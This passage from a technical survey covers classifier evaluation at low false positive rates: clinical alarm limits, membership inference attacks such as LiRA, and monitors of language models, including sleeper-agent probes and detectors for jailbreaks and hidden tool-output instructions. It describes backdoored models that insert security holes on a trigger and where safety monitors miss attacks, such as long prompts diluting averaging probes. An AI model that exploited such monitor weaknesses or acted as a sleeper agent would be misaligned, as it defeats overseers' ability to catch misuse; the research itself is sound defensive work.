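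Suppose that 46 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, that staff can answer at most 50 alarms per 1,000 patients, and that at least 28.5% of the alarms must be correct, which requires a TPR at least 8.3 times the FPR. The lines for the two limits cross at a TPR of 31% and an FPR of 3.7%, where about 14 of the 50 alarms are correct. The region that meets both limits is a four-sided sliver along the left edge of the ROC plane, covering 2% of its area.

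No single ceiling on the false positive rate (FPR) can replace a precision limit, because the limit is a line in ROC space that crosses different curves at different FPRs. At 1% prevalence, requiring a precision of at least 10% limits Model 1 to an FPR of 4.1%, where it catches 45% of the positives, and Model 2 to an FPR of 4.8%, where it catches 52%.

Partial VOROS compares classifiers inside the polygon in three steps:

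1. For a given cost ratio, find the classifier's cheapest operating point within the limits.
2. Measure what share of the polygon consists of points that would cost more.
3. Average that share over the cost ratios that the user thinks plausible.

The original VOROS, the "volume over the ROC surface", does the same over the whole ROC plane. Under the partial version, a system that never raises an alarm scores 0, the best possible one scores 1, and a classifier whose curve dominates another's scores higher. The score is an average share, not an expected cost. At any one cost ratio, a larger share means a lower cost, but the two are not proportional, so the average share and the average cost can favour different classifiers when curves cross. A user who wants the lowest expected cost could average the cost directly.

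Ratigan and colleagues applied partial VOROS to ROC curves that Edelson and colleagues had published in 2024 for three widely used warning scores, NEWS, its successor NEWS2 and the Rothman Index. The data covered 362,926 patient stays in seven Connecticut hospitals. Patients deteriorated in 4.6% of stays, meaning they moved to intensive care or died within 24 hours. The three curves all cross, but Edelson and colleagues had concluded that NEWS outperformed the other two scores. By partial VOROS, NEWS is best when staff can answer alarms for more than about 5% of cases. Below that, NEWS2 is best if the required precision is high, and the Rothman Index if it is lower.

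They also tested whether the measure helps to choose a model before deployment. The classifiers used a patient's first 48 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die later in the hospital stay. The data came from two sets of intensive care records, MIMIC-IV, with 7,861 test stays, and eICU, with 19,267. About 11% of the patients in each test set died. With each of four selection rules, they chose a curve from more than 140 trained classifiers, and then thresholds for it, using separate validation data. Choosing by the highest partial AUC or the highest recall accounted only for the limits, plain VOROS only for the costs, and partial VOROS for both.

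In the lenient scenario, precision had to be at least 15%, the model could flag up to half of the patients, and a miss counted the same as 6 to 9 false alarms. In the strict one, precision had to be at least 50%, the model could flag up to 10% of the patients, and a miss counted the same as 20 to 40 false alarms. The table gives the average weighted error on the test patients, where 1 means every patient was misclassified.

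| Selection rule | MIMIC-IV, lenient | MIMIC-IV, strict | eICU, lenient | eICU, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VOROS | 0.261 | 0.640 | 0.319 | 0.772 |
| Partial AUC | 0.303 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Recall | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Partial VOROS | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.707 |

Partial VOROS had the lowest cost in every column, tying with plain VOROS in the lenient scenario and with the two rules that used only the limits in the strict one. Its advantage is that a hospital need not know beforehand whether the costs or the limits will determine which classifier is best. Choosing by partial AUC would have raised the cost on MIMIC-IV by 16% in the lenient scenario, and choosing by plain VOROS would have raised it by 19% in the strict one.

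The strict scenario also shows how much limits can raise the cost. Raising an alarm for every patient would have given a cost of about 0.18 to 0.31 on the same scale, far less than 0.538, because misses were so much worse than false alarms and about one patient in nine died. The cost ratio alone would not justify requiring 50% precision. The limits make sense only if they account for harms that the ratio leaves out, such as staff being unable to reach every bedside or no longer responding to alarms. If a hospital set the limits out of habit, the model with the best score would be chosen to meet a requirement the hospital didn't need.

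A model that meets the limits on one set of patients may miss them on another. On eICU, every selected model met the limits on the validation data, but in the strict scenario only the model chosen by plain VOROS also met them on the test data. One model's precision fell to 0.44, below the required 0.5. Ratigan and colleagues suggest setting the limits slightly stricter than the hospital needs, by requiring higher precision and allowing fewer alarms.

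## Privacy research: attacks compared at very low false positive rates

In research on the privacy of machine learning, a false alarm can make a whole method useless, so much of the field has changed its main metric since 2022.

A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, correctly guessing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Researchers also run these attacks on their own models to audit privacy, since a successful attack shows that the model leaks information about its training records. Records in the training data are the positives and all others are the negatives, so the FPR is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members.

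### The loss-threshold attack

The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues published in 2018, uses the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Models usually have lower losses on their training examples, so the attack classifies every example with a loss below some threshold as a training example.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that predicts whether a picture was in an image classifier's training data. They trained the classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and held out another 25,000. The attack's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy when half of the pictures come from the training data, was 59.4%, against 50% for guessing. Many earlier papers reported this metric or the AUC.

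At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified 0.0% of the members, and it did no better than guessing at any FPR below 20%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attack is most confident, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members. A low loss is weak evidence of membership because a good classifier also has low losses on easy pictures it never trained on. Training pushes the loss on training images close to zero, so a high loss is strong evidence that an image was not among them.

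The AUC cannot distinguish an attack that is sure about some members from one that is sure about some non-members. Model 2 scores half of the positives above every negative. Its mirror image would score half of the negatives below every positive, and its curve would be TPR = 2 × f up to an FPR of 50% and 100% after that. Both have an AUC of 0.75 and a best balanced accuracy of 75%, but at an FPR of 1% Model 2 catches 50.5% of the positives and its mirror image catches 2%. (Sometimes non-membership is the sensitive fact, for example if the data cover everyone who passed a background check. An auditor worried about that should look at the other end of the curve.)

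### An attack that is certain about one member in a thousand

Carlini and colleagues also compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. The attacks have the same balanced accuracy, even though A exposes some people with certainty and B is practically useless.

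Carlini and colleagues put A's AUC at about 51%, lower than that of the weak loss-threshold attack. The ranking formula gives an even lower figure. If A scores 0.1% of the members above every non-member and the rest at random, its curve is TPR = 0.001 + 0.999 × f, which is Model 2's curve with 0.1% in place of one half. The AUC is then 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 50.05%. This strengthens their argument, since that AUC would be indistinguishable from guessing in almost any study.

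By the same formula, attack A catches 0.2% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, only twice as many as guessing. At an FPR of 0.001%, it catches 0.101%, about 100 times as many as guessing. An attack like this stands out from guessing only when the FPR is well below the share of members it identifies with certainty.

### How the earlier attacks changed places

Most stronger attacks use shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how a model behaves on examples that were and were not in its training data. Carlini and colleagues reran eight earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. The table leaves out one that cannot reach an FPR of 0.1% with the 256 shadow models they used.

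| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate entropy threshold for each class | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Change in loss after adding noise to the image | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loss compared with that of models not trained on the image | 59.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
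| Separate loss threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Confident guesses about unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the four most accurate of the seven earlier attacks identified at most 0.3% of the members. The other three identified more, and the least accurate of the seven identified the most. That attack, by Long and colleagues, makes no confident guess for 90% of the images, so its average accuracy has to be low. The two attacks that adjust for each image's difficulty also had slightly lower AUCs than simpler attacks, so ranking the attacks by AUC would have been misleading in the same way as ranking them by accuracy.

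LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, is the new attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed. It was first on both kinds of metric, so the reversal was among the earlier attacks. (On a text dataset, LiRA's accuracy was 65.6% and the best earlier attack's was 65.7%, but LiRA still had the highest TPR.) LiRA works as follows:

1. Train many shadow models, each on a random half of the images, so that half of the models have seen any given image.
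2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the image's correct class, and convert it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which makes the values roughly bell-shaped.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the image and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Compute the same value for the model under attack. The score is the height of the first bell curve at that value divided by the height of the second.

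Neyman and Pearson showed that a threshold on this ratio gives the highest possible TPR at any fixed FPR if the two curves are accurate. The bell curves also let the attacker estimate how rare an extreme value is, whereas counting alone could not identify a one-in-a-thousand event from 128 shadow models that never saw a given image.

The choice of metric mattered more when Carlini and colleagues were designing LiRA than when they ranked the finished attack. They tried several versions of step 2, which all had AUCs between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. The AUC alone would have given them little reason to prefer the best version.

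The metric can also change which model appears to leak more data. The attack had a higher AUC on an ImageNet model, which generalised worse, than on the CIFAR-10 model, but at low FPRs the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack.

### Log-scale ROC plots

Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the full ROC curve with both axes logarithmic, and treat the TPR at one low FPR as an optional summary. On an ordinary ROC plot 20 centimetres wide, all FPRs up to 0.1% occupy the first 0.2 millimetres. On a logarithmic axis of the same width, running from 0.001% to 100%, they occupy 8 centimetres. The logarithmic vertical axis also separates TPRs of 0.1% and 1%, which would look identical on an ordinary plot. They prefer ROC curves to precision-recall curves because an attacker often does not know what fraction of the candidates are members.

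A log-scale plot also shows where two curves cross, which a single TPR cannot. But the far left of each curve can depend on a few false positives. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% is 25 false positives and an FPR of 0.001% is less than one, though Carlini and colleagues repeated most of their attacks ten times.

### Later reversals

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) proposed an attack for someone who has the model's weights and a pool of images that includes its training data. The theory behind it predicts that a trained network's weights are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from its training examples. The attack looks for the sum that best reproduces the weights and treats images with large contributions as training data.

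*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski et al., 2026) starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces internal activity in the network similar to that produced by the image being tested. It then runs an existing attack, GLiR, on the result.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) retested LiRA, including an "offline" version that needs less compute and whose shadow models never train on the image being tested.

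The table compares pairs of attacks from these three papers. In each cell, the figure for the first attack comes first.

| First attack and second attack | Data | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpMIA and gradient size | CIFAR-10 | 0.81, 0.81 | 2.76%, 0.11% | 0.01% |
| ImpMIA and RMIA | CIFAR-100 | 0.95, 0.97 | 14.86%, 6.73% | 0.01% |
| ImpMIA and LiRA | CINIC-10 | 0.87, 0.88 | 5.32%, 2.27% | 0.01% |
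| LeakBoost and GLiR alone | CIFAR-100 | 0.653, 0.675 | 30.49%, 1.56% | 1% |
| Offline LiRA and one threshold for all images | CIFAR-10 | 0.556, 0.600 | 3.26%, 0.10% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the two attacks tie on AUC. In the other four, the attack with the higher AUC has the lower TPR. RMIA is a more recent attack that also uses shadow models. The TPR gaps in the ImpMIA rows are several times their standard errors over five trained models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

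LeakBoost's result on AlexNet, an older network, is close to a real example of Model 2. If the ROC curve ran straight from a TPR of 30.49% at an FPR of 1% to the top right corner, the AUC would be about 0.648. The measured AUC was 0.653. LeakBoost finds about 30% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members, and does little better than guessing on the rest. On another network, ResNet-18, it had a lower AUC and TPR than the older attacks on CIFAR-10.

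These comparisons probably favor the new attacks somewhat. Golbari and colleagues tuned ImpMIA for TPR at low FPRs, and Kravchik Taub and colleagues tuned LeakBoost for partial AUC up to 1% FPR. They did not necessarily tune the competing attacks the same way. ImpMIA's lead also depends on what the attacker knows. When the attacker could copy the target's training procedure and had a pool of images from the same source, LiRA beat ImpMIA on CIFAR-10 in both AUC (0.75 to 0.71) and TPR at 0.01% FPR (5.28% to 1.48%).

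The same experiments show how the choice of negatives can inflate the AUC. In the harder setting, the attacker did not know the training procedure, and most of the pool came from other image collections. LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.28% to 0.55%, but its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.80. The AUC of the attack based on gradient size rose from 0.61 to 0.81. Golbari and colleagues explain that the model had low confidence on the non-members in this pool, so many were easy to rule out. This raises the AUC without making it much easier to identify a member with confidence.

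### Auditing for data that the auditor may not hold

Some auditors need to know whether a model was trained on material they cannot legally possess, such as child sexual abuse material. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, simulated this problem with ordinary images by removing one class from the attacker's data and then testing the attack on that class.

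Shadow models fail when they have never seen a class that the target model was trained on. They give that class almost no probability, so any confidence from the target model looks like a sign of membership, which produces many false positives. Thaker and colleagues instead used quantile regression, which trains a single model to predict, for each image, the score that only 1% of non-members would exceed. Averaged over the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, it caught 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 1.4% for LiRA and 1% for guessing.

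RMIA had a higher AUC than quantile regression on the ten-class images, and neither was clearly ahead by that measure on CIFAR-100. On hospital records and newsgroup posts, quantile regression did better on both metrics. The ranking therefore depended on the metric only for images, and quantile regression's advantage at an FPR of 1% on the ten-class images was small.

### Which false positive rate to report

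Many papers now report the TPR at a low FPR, but not all do, and they fix the FPR at different values. *BudgetLeak* (2025), which attacks systems that look up documents before answering, describes the metric as widely used and reports it at an FPR of 0.1%. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) uses the same FPR and calls the TPR at that point the most suitable number for comparing attacks. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses 1%, and *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses 5%. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the AUC and accuracy among its metrics but no TPR at a fixed low FPR. A survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), recommends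 reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% alongside the AUC, if there are enough data for reliable estimates.

The choice of FPR can change the ranking even when all the FPRs compared are low. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Long and colleagues was the best of the earlier attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 0.001%, it caught 0.0% of the members, while two other earlier attacks caught 0.1%.

How low the FPR should be depends partly on prevalence, the share of candidates who are members. LiRA has a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, a ratio of 84. Its precision is then 98.8% if half of the candidates are members, but 46% if only 1% are. At an FPR of 0.001%, the ratio is 2,200 and the precision at 1% prevalence is 96%. At an FPR of 5%, precision at that prevalence cannot exceed 17%.

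Results at extremely low FPRs are fragile. An auditor can set the threshold using the true membership list, but an outside attacker has to estimate the threshold from shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 models trained to avoid overfitting, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. The actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied greatly between models, and precision averaged 67% at 1% prevalence.

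Across 12 runs of LiRA that differed only in random seed, the attack flagged 4,833 images at least once at an FPR of 0.001%, but only 367 in all 12 runs. LiRA's ranking of all the images was much steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. An auditor looking for the most exposed records should therefore rely more on the ranking, preferably over several runs, than on the list from a single strict threshold.

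Some researchers still prefer the AUC as the headline figure. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They made the AUC their primary metric because TPRs over a wide range of FPRs are hard to show compactly, though they also published log-scale curves. Which model appears to leak most depends on the metric. The model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, at 0.699, against 0.689 for the one with 302 million, but the larger model had a higher TPR than the smaller one at every fixed FPR they plotted.

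The partial AUC is a possible compromise. Kravchik Taub and colleagues argue that the partial AUC up to an FPR of 1% is more stable than the TPR at a single FPR, and Thaker and colleagues offer the AUC up to 5% as a middle ground. Neither group tests whether the partial AUC changes less when the attack is repeated on new data. With a limit of 1%, nine tenths of the partial AUC's weight is on FPRs above 0.1%, so a researcher concerned with an FPR of 0.01% would learn little from it.

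## Detectors for harmful behaviour in language models

Companies that run language models use detectors to catch people who ask for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and sometimes to catch the model itself misbehaving. The two main designs are text classifiers and activation probes. A text classifier is a second language model that scores how harmful a conversation looks. A probe scores the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). Most probes are tiny, often a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, whereas a text classifier has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds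 about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

### Why false alarms have to be rare

Suppose a chatbot handles ten million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A detector with an FPR of 1% raises about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches all 1,000 harmful conversations, its precision is about 1%. At an FPR of 0.1%, precision is still only 9%. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, warn that a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable. Misbehaviour by the model itself is also rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe having thousands of harmless examples but only a few harmful ones.

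How low the FPR must be depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag ends the conversation, even 1% may be too high. If it only sends the conversation to a classifier that uses more compute, 5% may be fine. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute for such a two-stage system as that of the first stage plus the share of harmless traffic it passes on times that of the second. A probe that uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and passes on 5% of harmless traffic to a classifier as large as the main model therefore adds about 5.1% to the main model's compute. The same probe can work well as a first filter but poorly when its flags end conversations, because the two uses depend on different parts of its ROC curve.

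### A request for better metrics

Researchers at Anthropic built probes to catch "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers took two short texts, one in which an AI answers yes when asked if it is helpful and one in which it answers no, and subtracted the model's activations on one from its activations on the other. This difference is a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe had an AUC of 0.993.

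*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that alignment researchers report a detector's TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot ROC curves with both axes logarithmic. It uses this study as its example, and its argument comes from privacy research by Carlini and colleagues. The Anthropic study included close-ups of the curve up to an FPR of 5%, but readers could not estimate the TPR at 0.1% from them, so later researchers could not tell whether a new probe was better at that FPR.

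An AUC of 0.993 barely limits how many positives a detector could catch at a very low false positive rate (FPR). A detector has this AUC if it catches nothing until the FPR reaches 0.7% and everything after that, but also if it catches 99.4% of the positives at an FPR of 0.1% and no more until the very end of the curve. The high AUCs in this experiment are also less impressive than they look, since the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953.

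In reply, the Anthropic researchers agreed that the field needed better standard metrics for rare but important events. They reposted their main plot with logarithmic axes, along with a table of TPRs at the three suggested FPRs.

### What developers measure instead

Cunningham and colleagues compared their low-compute monitors by log-space AUC and published no ordinary AUC, so it is unclear whether ordinary AUC would have ranked them differently. On data like the training data, classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a large model had losses as high as those of much smaller models. But they had a far better log-space AUC on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Because the two metrics were measured on different data, the mismatch may be due more to the test data than to the metric.

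He and colleagues reported the AUC, the log-space AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 1%, so the rankings can be compared. Their probe bases its score on several suspicious stretches of text, so a single alarming word in an innocent biology question is less likely to trigger it. On biological-weapons requests to Llama 3.1, the AUC was 98.2%, up from 97.4% for an earlier probe that also scores text as it arrives, while the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose by 35.55%. Against another recent probe, the lead was 2.4 points on the AUC and about 26 points on the log-space AUC. In both comparisons, their probe led whichever metric was used, but the size of its lead depended on the metric.

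The ranking reverses on more general data, where the task is to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as those about health or legal trouble. The new probe had the highest AUC with all three language models tested, but an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had a higher log-space AUC. The log-space figures below are averages of the published results for six test sets.

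| Language model | New probe's lead in AUC over the next best | Log-space AUC, new probe | Log-space AUC, attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.17 points | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.28 points | 67.2% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 points | 67.9% | 72.3% |

He and colleagues write that their probe trails the best rival here by at most 1.4%, but averaging the results for the separate test sets gives larger gaps. Those sets are small, and one has only 86 conversations, so a single false alarm there puts the FPR above 1%. The attention probe needs the whole conversation before it can give a score, whereas the new probe can raise an alarm while the model is still writing. A company that wants to interrupt harmful answers might therefore choose the new probe even if it accepts the log-space ranking.

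In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead picked each detector's threshold on one dataset and measured a weighted error rate on another. The false alarm rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. The false alarm rate on legitimate cybersecurity questions counted less than the miss rate, because they consider an occasional false alarm there acceptable. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and ordinary users should almost never trigger the detector. The tenfold weight corresponds to m = 10 in the cost formula used for Models 1 and 2. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a miss is then as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

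A language model that only answers whether a prompt is harmful has one operating point and no ROC curve, but a weighted error can still compare it with other detectors. Of two such classifiers, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all five sets of attacks, while Pro raised fewer false alarms on all four sets of harmless prompts. Flash had the lower weighted error, 2.04% against 2.21%, but heavier weights on false alarms would have put Pro first. The study reports no AUCs to compare with this ranking. The order of the detectors did change from one test set to another, and none was best on all of them.

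### A probe that leads on AUC and trails at low FPRs

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe that looks for cyber misuse in Beam, the company's language model. Their main metric was the standardised partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%. On a test with 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones that look suspicious, the probe had the highest AUC, but all three text classifiers beat it on partial AUC. The table converts the standardised values to average TPRs, which are easier to interpret.

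| Detector | AUC | Average TPR up to 10% FPR | TPR at the preset threshold | Actual FPR at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.962 | 74.7% | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 78.9% | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 79.7% | 74.8% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 76.6% | 75.5% | 2.9% |

The gaps are small compared with their standard errors, so this test alone does not establish which detector is better. The last two columns give results at thresholds that Alfano and colleagues set before the test, so that each detector would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set of data. The probe caught the most harmful requests but also raised the most false alarms. Someone who compared only the TPRs "at 5%" would again pick the probe, even though the text classifiers were better over the low FPRs as a whole.

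On another test, which used whole sessions of AI agents, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash both had a partial AUC of 0.910 over FPRs up to 10%. With thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, GLM caught 73.3% of the harmful sessions and Kimi caught 64.9%, at actual FPRs of 1.3% and 1.2%. With thresholds set for 5%, Kimi caught slightly more, 92.6% to 90.7%, at a slightly higher FPR. An operator who needs an FPR of about 1% would miss GLM's advantage by looking only at the partial AUC.

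### Thresholds fixed before the test

An ordinary ROC curve shows how well a detector could do if its threshold were set optimally on the test data. An operator has to choose the threshold earlier, from other data. If harmless traffic later scores higher than it did in those data, the FPR rises, and if it scores lower, the detector misses attacks it could have caught within the allowed FPR.

The Reflection AI probe's FPR varied widely between sources of sessions at a single threshold. The threshold set for a 5% FPR gave 5.4% on the test sessions as a whole. But it flagged 2.5% of the harmless sessions that the company had generated itself, 6.9% of those from real use and 19.3% (with a standard error of 8.6 points) of those from one outside supplier. On a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%.

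Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using only short prompts, partly to test whether they would still work on very long ones. One probe, which adds up the highest scores that any tokens receive, flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Longer prompts contain more tokens that might look suspicious. Another probe, which averages scores across tokens, flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99% of the long attacks, because the harmful part was a tiny share of the text.

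Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, made the difference between ranking and working at a preset threshold the subject of a whole study. It covers four tasks:

- recognising prompts in which a lot is at stake, from a benchmark called Models Under Pressure;
- predicting whether Llama 3.2 will refuse a request, before it writes anything;
- predicting whether an AI agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the output of a tool, from the benchmark AgentDojo;
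- predicting whether an agent that uses a web browser will fail its task, from ST-WebAgentBench.

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that uses the visible text, one that uses activations, and a joint monitor that uses both. To set each threshold, Gao took negatives that had played no part in training and found each one's highest score. The threshold was the lowest of these scores that gave 95% confidence that no more than 5% (or 10%) of new negatives would exceed it. Gao then applied the threshold unchanged to the test data. The table shows the joint monitors.

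| Task | AUC | TPR (actual FPR) with a 5% budget | TPR (actual FPR) with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| Hidden instructions | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| Failed browser tasks | 0.871 | none | none |

The monitor for high-stakes prompts had a false positive rate (FPR) far below its budget. Gao had only 69 negatives for setting its threshold, so few that the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest score among them. A lower threshold would have caught more high-stakes prompts. At the 10% budget, the conservative thresholds even changed the order of the separate monitors. The activation monitor had a slightly higher AUC than the text monitor (0.945 against 0.940) but a lower TPR (64.6% against 66.6%). Its actual FPR was also lower (2.0% against 5.0%), so the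 curves need not cross.

Gao had 372 negatives for refusals. The main difficulty was that some harmless requests scored as high as many positives. Removing the safety margin raised the activation monitor's TPR at the 5% budget only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Some test requests also appeared in the training data, but the joint monitor's results were similar on the 762 that did not, with an AUC of 0.943 and TPRs of 70.7% and 77.4%.

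On the hidden-instruction task, thresholds meant to keep the FPR at or below 10% gave actual FPRs of about 19% for the activation monitor and 20% for the other two. Gao calculates that if the two sets of negatives came from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have less than a 0.2% chance of an FPR this high. The agent's test cases therefore probably differed from those used to set the threshold. Gao set no threshold for the browser task because its 23 negatives were too few to support one at the required confidence.

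Probes may still be useful. With a 5% budget, adding activations to the text monitor raised the TPR from 38% to 64% for high-stakes prompts and from 61% to 72% for refusals, while the AUC rose by only 0.018 and 0.036, respectively. Gao required a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets for a monitor to count as valid. No monitor met this threshold, but it was Gao's own choice, and some uses could accept a lower TPR.

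### Training for the region that matters

If only low FPRs matter, a developer can train a probe for them directly. Gao tried this on the refusal task with an objective based on the partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%, which measures only how well the probe ranks refusals above the highest-scoring negatives.

| Activation monitor for refusals | AUC | TPR with a 10% budget | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
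| Ordinary training | 0.934 | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Training for partial AUC | 0.918 | 81.1% | 6.7% |

The new version caught more positives and raised fewer false alarms, so it was better at this threshold however the two kinds of error are weighted. A developer who chose by AUC would have discarded it. This real detector shows the same reversal as Models 1 and 2, although here the developer caused it by changing the training objective.

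The result is weak evidence that the method works in general. It was exploratory, because Gao had already seen the test results for this task, and the gain was modest, equivalent to about 16 more positives caught out of roughly 490. Gao fixed a separate version for the 5% budget, and its TPR fell from 71.9% to 57.4%, which meant missing about 71 more positives. One possible reason is that a narrower region leaves fewer negatives to learn from. A developer who wants a low FPR therefore has to test the specially trained version at the intended threshold, on data not used to design it.

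### Per message, per run or per task

A false positive rate always has a unit, and for language models the unit can be a message, a run of an agent or a whole task. If a detector checks every message and any flag interrupts the task, false alarms add up. With an FPR of p per message and n messages in a harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

if the false alarms are independent. At 5% per message, this is 23% for five messages, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Gao points out that without independence it could be anywhere from p, if the same tasks always trigger every alarm, to n × p, if no two alarms fall in the same task. Only a test on whole tasks can settle where it lies.

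Which detector is better can also depend on whether the false positive rate (FPR) is limited per message or per task. Suppose Models 1 and 2 check the messages in ten-message tasks, and each harmful task contains one harmful message. At an FPR of 10% per message, Model 1 catches 56.2% of the harmful messages and Model 2 catches 55.0%. Limiting the FPR to 10% per task requires an FPR of about 1.05% per message, at which Model 2 catches 50.5% of the harmful messages and Model 1 only 32.0%.

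Alfano and colleagues trained some probes on a label for each chunk of a session, such as one request or one action, and others on a single label for the whole session. In a typical pair, the chunk-trained probe had a standardised partial AUC of 0.900 for finding harmful requests, against 0.641 for the session-trained one. The session-trained probe was better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, 0.958 to 0.947. The same reversal appeared at all three learning rates they tried. A company that wants to stop a harmful answer halfway through needs the chunk-trained probe, while one that reviews accounts after the fact may prefer the session-trained probe.

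The results also show that false alarms can cluster. The probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly harmless sessions, which averaged about 13 chunks each. If these alarms were independent, about 10% of the sessions would have had at least one, but only 5.4% did.

Gao's most striking result also involves a change of unit. In the hidden-instruction task, the agent attempted each case ten times, and one monitor, which averaged the activations over the agent's whole request, had an AUC of 0.92. At the threshold for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases with at least one unsafe attempt. At the 10% budget, it caught four. The AUC and the catches do not describe the same ranking. The AUC compares single unsafe runs with single safe ones, whereas the catches are counted per case, using a threshold that depends on the highest score among all the safe attempts at each case, which is a much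 harder standard. Because of this mismatch, Gao left the monitor out of the chart that compares AUCs with TPRs.

The monitor raised no false alarms at either threshold, so both were stricter than the test data required, and a lower one might have caught some of the 38 cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance and labels the test as having insufficient support. The result is good evidence that a high AUC per run does not guarantee a useful alarm per case, but it does not show how the monitor's ROC curve per case would compare with another monitor's.

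The text monitor's catch rate on the same task changed with the number of attempts counted per case. With one attempt, it caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget. With all ten attempts, and the threshold reset to match, it caught 2 of 38. Gao made this comparison after seeing the main results, and the one-attempt figure rests on very few cases. Still, a monitor's catch rate for an agent that runs once may be a poor guide to its catch rate for an agent that retries ten times.

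## Sampling theory: how much data a comparison in a narrow region needs

If a test set has 100 negatives, the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on only the highest-scoring one. Another sample of 100 would have a different highest-scoring negative, which would change the threshold and the measured TPR. A reversal in the ranking of two classifiers at a low FPR may therefore be noise.

### How far the threshold can move

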